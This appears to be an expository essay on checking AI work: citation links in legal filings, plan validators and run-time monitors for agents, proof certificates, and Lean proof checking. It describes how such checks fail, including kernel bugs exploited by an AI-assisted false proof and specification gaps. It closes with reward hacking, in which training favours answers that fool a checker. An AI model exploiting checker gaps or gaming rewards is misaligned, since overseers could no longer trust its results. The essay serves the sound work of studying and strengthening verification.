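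A machine cannot check a lawyer's signed certificate that the citations in a filing have been verified. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) argues that such certificates "change paperwork, not practice", because lawyers already had a duty to check their sources. It proposes that every citation in an electronic filing include a working link to an official site or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to link an invented case would find out before filing that it does not exist.

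Some courts have taken partial steps toward machine-checkable citations. Since 2020, an order of New York's Commercial Division has allowed its judges to require links to legal authorities, according to the same article. An Illinois court system is implementing a hyperlink rule, and eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) reports that several judges elsewhere plan to watch the results. The federal court for eastern Missouri permits links but doesn't require them, and its *Rule 2.16 (FRCP 7) Hyperlinks in Electronically Filed Documents* forbids lawyers to use them in place of standard citations.

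The proposed rule would exempt people without lawyers unless a judge decided otherwise. That is a large gap, because they accounted for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, by Vaquill's count in October 2026.

A court could close the gap by running the lookup itself. Since 2015, the Texas appeals courts have used a filing system that automatically links to the cases and statutes cited in a brief, according to TypeLaw's *A Guide to Citation Hyperlinking Requirements in State and Federal Courts*. So software can resolve many ordinary legal citations without people changing how they write them. A similar system could flag each citation that matches nothing, and a clerk could check those few by hand.

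Links and lookups would help less with the errors that are now becoming common. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem is often false quotations or false statements of law. A program with fixed rules can check the quotations by searching the linked opinion for the exact words. It can't determine whether a lawyer has quoted selectively or paraphrased the case accurately.

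Models are not yet reliable enough to take over that part. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve documents before answering. The proposed hyperlink rule therefore leaves lawyers solely responsible for describing their authorities fairly.

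## Can an agent's plan be checked before it acts?

Actions such as making a payment or cancelling a booking are hard to undo, whereas a reader can discard an answer with a false citation. If an agent writes its plan as a list of typed actions, a program can check the whole list before the agent acts. A plan that passes can still fail, because the agent may depart from it or the plan's assumptions may turn out to be wrong.

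### How a validator steps through a plan

Planning researchers usually write such plans in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file lists the types of objects, the facts that can hold and the available actions. A task file gives the particular objects, the goal and the facts that hold at the start.

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, define an action *a* by three sets of facts. The facts in pre(a) must hold before the action, those in add(a) become true, and those in del(a) become false. If s is the set of facts that hold beforehand, the set afterwards is

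s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means that the validator takes out the deleted facts and puts in the added ones. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

Suppose the company with invoice 118 now wants a delivery note for every payment, and gives its agent three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
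| match(invoice, note) | The note is for this invoice | matched | nothing |
| approve(invoice) | matched | approved | nothing |
| pay(invoice) | approved, unpaid | paid | unpaid |

At the start, invoice 118 is unpaid and note 54 is for invoice 118. The goal is that invoice 118 is paid. The agent proposes this plan:

1. match(118, 54)
2. pay(118)
3. approve(118)

The validator applies step 1 and adds the fact that invoice 118 is matched. Step 2 requires the invoice to be both unpaid and approved, but it is only unpaid, so the validator stops there and reports the missing fact. No money has moved, because the validator only updates its own list of facts. If the agent swaps steps 2 and 3, the plan passes. A plan that paid the invoice twice would fail at the second payment, because the first payment deletes "unpaid".

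The standard validator for PDDL is VAL. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes the two errors it can find: an action whose preconditions do not hold, and a plan that ends without reaching the goal. A plan that matched and approved invoice 118 but did not pay it would have the second error.

Such a checker can be very small. The one in *SAGE* (2026), for a simulated household robot, has about 250 lines of hand-written rules, uses no language model and takes time proportional to the length of the plan. Software can also work out how to repair some errors from the errors themselves. In *GAVEL* (2026), when a robot's plan takes an object out of a closed container, the software adds the steps of going to the container and opening it. It goes back to the language model only when it can't find a repair itself.

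### What argument types catch

A type check rejects pay(54), because 54 is a delivery note and not an invoice. It can do this without information about which invoices are unpaid. But it accepts pay(118) before the approval, and pay(117) when the agent meant 118. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives similar cases in which a call has the right form but uses an out-of-date identifier or updates a record that does not exist yet.

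Type checking can catch more if operations take permissions as arguments. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which every operation on files, the network or a model takes a token as an argument. The system issues tokens only for what a person has allowed, and the type checker rejects a network call in any program without a network token. Agents can therefore write new tools without gaining new permissions. Part of this protection is not proved, since the system relies on its build process to prevent agents from forging tokens.

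### Rules over the whole sequence

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's plan against a company's policy. In one example, a customer wants to cancel an airline reservation. The policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The model's plan looks up the reservation, works out the hours since booking, and either cancels or refuses. Every call in the plan has arguments of the right types, but the plan never checks whether the customer has flown.

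Soteria catches the omission with a rule about the sequence of calls:

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Soteria turns the plan and the rules into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, which has to prove them for every path through the plan. One rule is that before the agent cancels a reservation, it must have checked that reservation and found that none of its flights had been flown. Soteria also checks that the agent can't get stuck. If one branch covered bookings less than 24 hours old and the other covered bookings more than 24 hours old, Soteria would reject the plan because a booking exactly 24 hours old would have no next step.

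Another rule requires the amount of a refund to come from the reservation record, which stops the agent from inventing a figure. The rule tracks only where the number came from, so on its own it would also allow a refund of twice the fare. Rules can also require later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks each action as it comes can't determine, when the agent writes the file, whether the agent will read it back.

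A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. The researchers were still correcting rules and adding missing ones while they audited the results.

### Models that propose and validators that accept

A few years ago, language models could hardly plan. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes how repeated failures on planning benchmarks led to the "LLM-Modulo" view, in which a model proposes plans and an external verifier checks them.

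The models have since caught up with specialized planning software. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in PDDL and checked each answer with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini still solved 231 when all the names in the tasks were replaced with random strings. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

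Each model had one attempt per task. Even the best model failed on 115 tasks, but the validator VAL discarded invalid plans, so none of those failures could pass as a solution. The conventional planners usually needed only seconds on one processor core, so they remain the more efficient choice when the task is already in PDDL.

Sending a rejected plan back with the validator's report helps weaker models most. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five rounds of correction on a block-stacking puzzle and on a version of it with meaningless names.

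| Model | Puzzle, unaided | Puzzle, with feedback | Renamed, unaided | Renamed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

These models are old, and the table probably overstates the effect of feedback. In a separate test of each component, GPT-4o solved 55.0% of the ordinary puzzles with the improved prompt alone, so feedback added only 14.5 points. Feedback also did little for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on the renamed puzzles, which suggests that error reports don't help a model much if it can't follow the rules of the task.

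The number of rounds of correction a model needs also varies. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 88% of 50 block puzzles at first, 98% after one round and 100% after two. The smaller o1-mini rose from 30% to 68% over four rounds. Some current models may not need the help on such puzzles. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of planning tasks with or without a system built around PDDL, but GPT-5.4 did much better with the system and solved every task in three of the sets.

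Validators can also supply feedback during training. Verma and colleagues used VAL's reports to teach models to reason through preconditions and effects, and up to 94% of the resulting plans were valid.

Repeated attempts are safe only if the validator is sound. With a sound validator such as VAL, extra rounds only take more time and money. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) studies loops in which the validator may accept an invalid plan or reject a valid one. Each extra round with such a validator gives an invalid plan another chance to be accepted.

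Company policies are harder to satisfy than the rules of a block puzzle, but the same loop of checking and retrying works. In He and colleagues' airline tests, 33 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed on the first attempt, and 65 passed within eight retries. The model could use sub-plans that the researchers had already verified for standard procedures such as refunds. When it had to write each plan from scratch, only 38 of 60 ever passed.

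### Testing each action as it happens

An agent with a verified plan can still depart from it. A study by He and colleagues tested this by adding the parts of Soteria one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, runs on 50 airline tasks broke the rules 13 times with unchecked plans, 10 times with verified plans, and 12 times with sub-plans as well. Violations fell to zero only when a monitor also checked every call against the rules and blocked any that would break one.

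Other systems rely on run-time tests alone. In *AgentSpec* (2025), developers write rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as making the model re-examine its action. Testing the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while whole runs took about 10 to 25 seconds. *VIGIL* (2026) derives its rules from the written instructions that come with an agent's add-on skills. Deriving the rules took 4.38 seconds per run, nearly all of it for one call to a language model that translates the instructions. The check itself took 0.27 seconds. In one case, VIGIL detected that an agent had overwritten an existing file, which its instructions prohibited.

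He and colleagues compared Soteria with AgentSpec and with agents that had the policy only as text. The table gives the share of the airline tasks each agent completed without breaking a rule, followed by the total number of violations.

| Model | Policy as text | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% (29) | 50% (8) | 60% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% (25) | 36% (14) | 62% (0) |
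| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% (28) | 26% (21) | 70% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% (11) | 56% (7) | 88% (0) |

Soteria's zeros are expected because its monitor blocks the same violations that the score counts, so the completion rates are better evidence. A blocked agent could look at its plan to see what to do next, which probably explains much of the gain in completion. Blocking can also help an agent finish by preventing a wrong change to the data that would have made the task impossible to complete, according to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026).

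AgentSpec kept between 62% and 86% of the airline runs free of violations, depending on the model. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a rival system that estimates how a run is likely to continue, criticizes AgentSpec's rules because experts have to write them for each task, and rules written by a language model may be incomplete or wrong.

A monitor can also refuse actions that the policy allows. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) analyzes this as a trade-off between letting unsafe actions through and blocking compliant ones. The main comparison by He and colleagues counts violations and completed tasks but not wrongful refusals, so it shows the effect of those refusals only indirectly. On a benchmark of long file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a monitor completed 30.2% of tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. Some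 tasks may have gone unfinished because the monitor was too strict, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. On the file and document tasks, which needed only one plan each, Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

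### Certificates for single actions

Two proposals from 2026 make the agent supply the evidence, as Necula's code producers did. In the more developed one, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), every tool call comes with a Lean proof that the call will not break an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and only then makes the call.

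In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros in total, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. If it has already committed 900 euros and wants to book another night for at most m euros, it must prove that 900 + m ≤ 2,000, so the family doesn't need to set a separate limit on each payment. The agent must also prove that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7. If the rating is 5, that statement is false and no proof exists.

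For the general case, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i can lead from state s to state s′. The agent sees only part of the state, so it must prove two things for every s that satisfies the contract and fits what it sees:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.
- C(s′) holds for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.

The second condition covers every outcome that the model of the tool allows, including states in the middle of a call. Without the first condition, a call that the model does not cover at all would pass automatically. The state may change while the agent works on its proof, so the proof has to remain valid for a stated number of the Airlock's steps.

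Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every moment until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. They assume that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed, and that D includes everything a tool might do. To extend the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the world, they also assume that the records are accurate, that the contract's terms are enough to protect the parties, and that the agent has no other way to act.

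They leave the difficulty of finding proofs in practice to future work. It matters a great deal, because an agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, even when the action is harmless. Simple budget sums should be easy for Lean's automatic tools, and progress in proving programs correct suggests models could handle much harder cases.

The other proposal uses cryptography. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a policy into an expression that equals zero exactly when an action complies. Suppose the agent must pay exactly 4,200 euros. If *a* is the amount and *c* is a currency code, with 1 for euros, the rule "a = 4,200 and c = 1" becomes

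(a − 4,200)² + (c − 1)²

Neither square can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both parts of the rule hold. A payment of 4,300 euros gives a sum of 10,000. For "or", the translation multiplies the two expressions instead of adding them.

The agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof that it has data for which the expression is zero. The certificate also identifies the policy, the action and the approved settings of the proof system. The receiver can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation and, in some versions, without seeing the private data. With those versions, the company's bank could confirm that a delivery note matches an invoice without reading either document.

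The certificate proves, with a very small chance of error, only that the data satisfy the translated policy. If the policy doesn't tie the delivery note to a trusted source, for example by requiring a supplier's signature, an invented note would pass. The receiver also has to trust the program that translates the policy and whoever chose the cryptographic settings. Gabbay outlines the method and lists the resources needed to produce proofs among the open questions. Both proposals have a mathematical basis, but they don't yet show that agents could do useful work under them with a reasonable amount of resources.

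### When the plan doesn't match the task

A validator checks a plan against a description of what each action does. In that description, the pay action always results in a paid invoice, but the bank may reject the transfer. Soteria therefore compares each tool's result with the one given in the tool's description, and stops the run if they differ, because the plan's verification no longer holds. This catches only errors that show up in the result. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that even when the records show a payment within budget, the service may have made an extra charge.

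Checking effects by observation is less reliable than checking preconditions in a list. In *As Expected?* (2026), a language model predicted the effect of each action and then judged whether the effect had occurred. It was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%). In the hard cases, where the action had changed something and the model had to decide whether the change was the expected one, it was right in 44 of 68 (65%).

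Tasks also change as the agent learns more. Corrêa and colleagues' tasks state everything at the start, but an airline customer may mention a second passenger halfway through the conversation. Committing to a plan too early can then do harm. In a pilot for *VReAct* (2026), one of 12 runs that followed a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of 15 runs without a plan. The two groups are too small to settle anything, and they came from different configurations.

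Proof-carrying contracts avoid the problem because the agent proves one call at a time and can change its mind after each result. But checking calls one at a time can miss a failure that a check of the whole plan could catch. The travel agent could spend 950 euros on each of the first two nights without breaking the contract, leaving only 100 for the third, and the family would not get its trip.

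Free text is the hardest part of an action to check, because a format check accepts any sentence, as in the "reason for payment" field for invoice 118. A program can check the recipient and attachment of an email to a supplier, but the promise that costs the company money may be in the body.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on an expert, such as a particular model with a fixed prompt. In the travel contract, this expert rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and proofs can then use the recorded rating as a fact. The arithmetic in those proofs is certain, but the rating is still a model's judgment, and Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to get a better rating.

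## What does a passed formal check leave open?

Unlike the travel contract, a theorem in pure mathematics does not depend on anyone's rating of a hotel. Mathematicians can define all their terms inside a proof assistant, so a passed check ought to establish more in mathematics than in any other field. Readers have also come to expect such checks of AI-written mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-stalled problems, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

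A passed check shows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the software works. Somebody still has to find out whether the software works and whether the formal statement means what the author claims in ordinary language.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 mathematics problems. Within a day, it withdrew three of them because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). It also estimated that each result had taken about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less time than a mathematician needs to check a research paper.

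About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena Project, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean. The three withdrawn papers had none. The mistake was a sign error, which Lean would have caught in any proof that included the faulty step. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. If 55% of the papers have no code, there is a one in six chance that three unrelated withdrawals would all be papers without code. If the three papers share a single error, that chance is higher.

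The Xena post sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. The post reports no reason to expect OpenAI's papers to fail, but notes that for many of them nobody has yet done all the tests.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A person who knows both Lean and the subject |
| 2. Does the code compile? | A computer with enough memory |
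| 3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | A program that has a trusted copy of the statement |
| 4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's own checker? | Other, independent checkers |

### When the formal statement differs from the claim

Fermat's Last Theorem says that when n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The Xena post gives this attempt to state it in Lean:

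```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, but nobody can prove it. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because the author will notice that no proof works. A proof of a formal statement F establishes the paper's claim C only if F implies C. The misstated Fermat theorem implies the real one, since it covers the same numbers and more, but it is false and so has no proof. The specification gap is more harmful when F is weaker than C, because the author may then prove F, and Lean will accept the proof, while C remains unproved.

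*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives an extreme example of a mistranslated claim. The original claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal version is that every prime equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true but applies to no numbers, and Lean accepts a very short proof of it.

The gaps in OpenAI's release are less absurd, but of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the Xena post calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily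 assume that it did.

A formal statement is sometimes hard to compare with the claim it is meant to express because its meaning depends so heavily on its definitions. Stating Fermat's theorem takes only whole numbers and powers. Both are in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts have checked its definitions carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what is in Mathlib.

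The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, a few groups that belong to no general family. The Xena post says its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and it calls the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that they are right.

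Axiom's proof is itself evidence that the library defines the sporadic groups correctly. If the library defined one wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But this reasoning does not cover definitions that are too loose. If almost any group satisfied one of the definitions on the list, the theorem would be easy to prove and would mean very little. People who audit such a statement should therefore look hardest for definitions that admit too many groups.

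### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Even if Lean has confirmed the right theorem, the proof in the paper may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They wrote a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and p(x) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

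Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. A lemma in the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of a certain solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it assumes more than the lemma does. The paper and the code also give different bounds on the effect of pressure and prove them by different arguments.

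They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. This matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse a step. For example, someone who needs the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean code for it.

Such mismatches are likely because the model revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the statement, and nothing in that process compares the code with the paper. If the paper's argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, because then someone has to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result,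 so it gives little indication of how often a careful translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more broadly to the October release in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue, as they did with Alan Perlis in the 1970s, that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and using it in their own work, and that 722 papers at once use up the attention this requires. They are right that a passed check doesn't show that anyone has understood the proof. But a passed check can also save attention, since a referee who knows that Lean has confirmed the main theorem can spend less time looking for a fatal error and more on the ideas.

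### Running the check

Necula and Lee's kernel could check a packet filter in a few milliseconds, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. At Anthropic's request, the Xena post's author looked at the proof, using a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete files, and ran out of memory while trying to compile it. The proof compiled only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

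De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions an even larger project of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. In principle anyone can repeat the check on a proof that large, but few people have the hardware.

Old code can also stop compiling when Lean changes. *The Footprint Moved*, an article on the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, reports that in November 2026 the site's agents asked the four Xena questions about its 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which version to use. The agents repaired both files without changing any theorem. They also compared the files with the site's text and corrected 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved.

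A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean's manual advises people to treat AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person first puts the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the AI's code in a sandbox and exports the proof. It then checks the proof again outside the sandbox, where the AI's code can't interfere, and confirms that the proof matches the trusted statement. Lean's documentation notes that this protects the user only if the trusted statement is correct and the sandbox is secure.

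Some proofs use compiled code to carry out long calculations, so trusting the proof also means trusting the compiler. With the help of GPT-5.6, researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of a Lean function for cutting up text gave a different answer from the function's logical definition (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The two answers contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The part of Lean that checks proofs was not at fault, and Lean's developers have since corrected the function.

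### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the kernel is the small part of the program that does the final check of each proof. If the kernel has a bug, Lean may accept a false theorem even when the formal statement matches the intended claim and the proof has no visible gaps.

The Collatz conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it.

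The error was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel dropped some arguments of one complicated kind of data type before checking them, so a badly formed argument could get through and lead to a contradiction. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, and the kernel now checks those arguments.

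Accounts differ on how a second checker performed: nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says that nanoda accepted Kumar's disproof too, and that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. The release notes by Lean's developers (2026) explain that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. The disproof also exploited a second, unrelated bug in nanoda, which was fixed about a week before the kernel's bug came to light. The disproof therefore passed an outdated copy of nanoda, and a current copy would have rejected it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

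Paulson's remark was soon out of date. By 1 August, an OpenAI researcher using a cybersecurity AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura said nanoda caught all of them. These were bugs that experts had gone looking for, not false theorems that somebody had published, but they show that the second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

AI has made these bugs easier to find. Lean's developers (2026) report that Patrick Hulin found another one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol just before the Collatz affair. The release notes for Lean's August version (2026) list twelve changes to make the kernel safer, though not all of them fix actual bugs. According to the notes, two of the bugs could have let a false proof past the comparator tool unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda. Paulson notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, an older proof assistant,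 and in many others.

### Why several kernels are safer than one

A false proof can pass two kernels only if each has a bug that it exploits. Suppose a false proof has a 1% chance of passing each kernel. If those chances were independent, it would have a 0.01% chance of passing both.

Real kernels are not fully independent. The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as the official Lean kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. A single proof can also combine two different bugs, as Kumar's did, and an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might search for such a combination. Additional kernels therefore help most when different people write them in different languages and users keep them all up to date. Bugs in these kernels can also make them reject valid proofs, but people can use the disagreement between kernels to locate the problem.

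Lean now comes with four extra kernels, de Moura reports in his October article. They include nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean under the heavy supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of a contradiction, which rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche is still fast, and with eight threads it checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

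Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and on its runtime, the software that supports a Lean program while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, creating a fourth kernel called con-ron, and proved that it follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler as well, so checking a proof with both kernels protects well against such bugs.

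Relying on con-leche is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. DeMillo and Lipton count such a regress among the fatal weaknesses of automated proof, but here it is a fairly mild limit. Con-leche could accept a contradiction because of its algorithm only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted the consistency proof, which nobody wrote to exploit a bug. Other kernels, such as nanoda, don't depend on that proof and would also have to accept the false theorem.

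Size is a more practical problem. De Moura says the current way of running the extra kernels does not scale to the largest projects. For now, the largest proofs are the hardest to check a second time, and they are also the ones people are least able to read.

Extra kernels can't narrow the specification gap, because they all check the same statement. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The real conjecture says that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. The misleading version requires, in effect, only that (p + q) − n is 0. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore meet the requirement for every even n from 6 upwards.

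The proof passed all six of Lean's kernel checks, correctly, because the statement is true. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the correct sum only for 6. This is one constructed example, so it does not show how often such errors occur by accident. It does suggest that trying a statement on specific numbers is a simple precaution, since testing this one on 20 would have revealed the mistake.

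### A verified program with two bugs

Programs raise further difficulties, because they run on real machines and read files that strangers have made. Lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems says that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This property alone doesn't rule out a program that returns its input uncompressed, but Lean-zip's other proofs cover the compression method itself.

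In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who reported the Collatz bug three months later, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. As Gopinathan describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the agent received a copy without the theorems and documentation, because knowing about the proofs might have made it give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many strange inputs and check for crashes. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

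It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks archive files. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A tiny file with an enormous recorded size could therefore crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check. Nobody had proved any theorem about lean-zip's archive reader, so the bug contradicted none of the proofs.

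The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. When a program asked for an extremely large array, the runtime's calculation of the memory needed wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. Every version of Lean had this bug, and it could affect any program that used such arrays. Gopinathan reported it, and a fix was awaiting approval when the article appeared.

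Gopinathan considers the experiment mostly a success for verification. Earlier tests of the CompCert compiler had a similar outcome, with researchers finding bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations.

The two bugs need different remedies. Lean-zip's developers could specify and prove that the archive reader never reserves more memory than the file justifies. No theorem about lean-zip's Lean code could have exposed the runtime bug, because such theorems assume that the runtime works. A theorem about the compiled machine code, like the one for xv6, would not need that assumption.

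## Do models learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task?

Gaps like the one behind lean-zip's archive bug matter more when a checker supplies the reward in training, because training makes accepted answers more likely, whatever the reason they were accepted. Reward hacking means earning a training reward without doing what the developers wanted. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately rewarded their sneaky prover for fooling a verifier, but models have also learned to exploit checkers when nobody intended it. This doesn't always happen, and the damage depends on which wrong outputs the checker accepts.

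### How training amplifies a gap

Most of the experiments in this section use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the checker gives each answer a reward R. The training software then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = R − average reward of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task, of which seven are honest attempts that fail and one returns a constant that happens to pass. The average reward is 1/8, so the constant gets an advantage of 7/8 and each honest attempt gets −1/8. The model becomes more likely to return constants, even if changing a single line would have made one of the honest attempts work.

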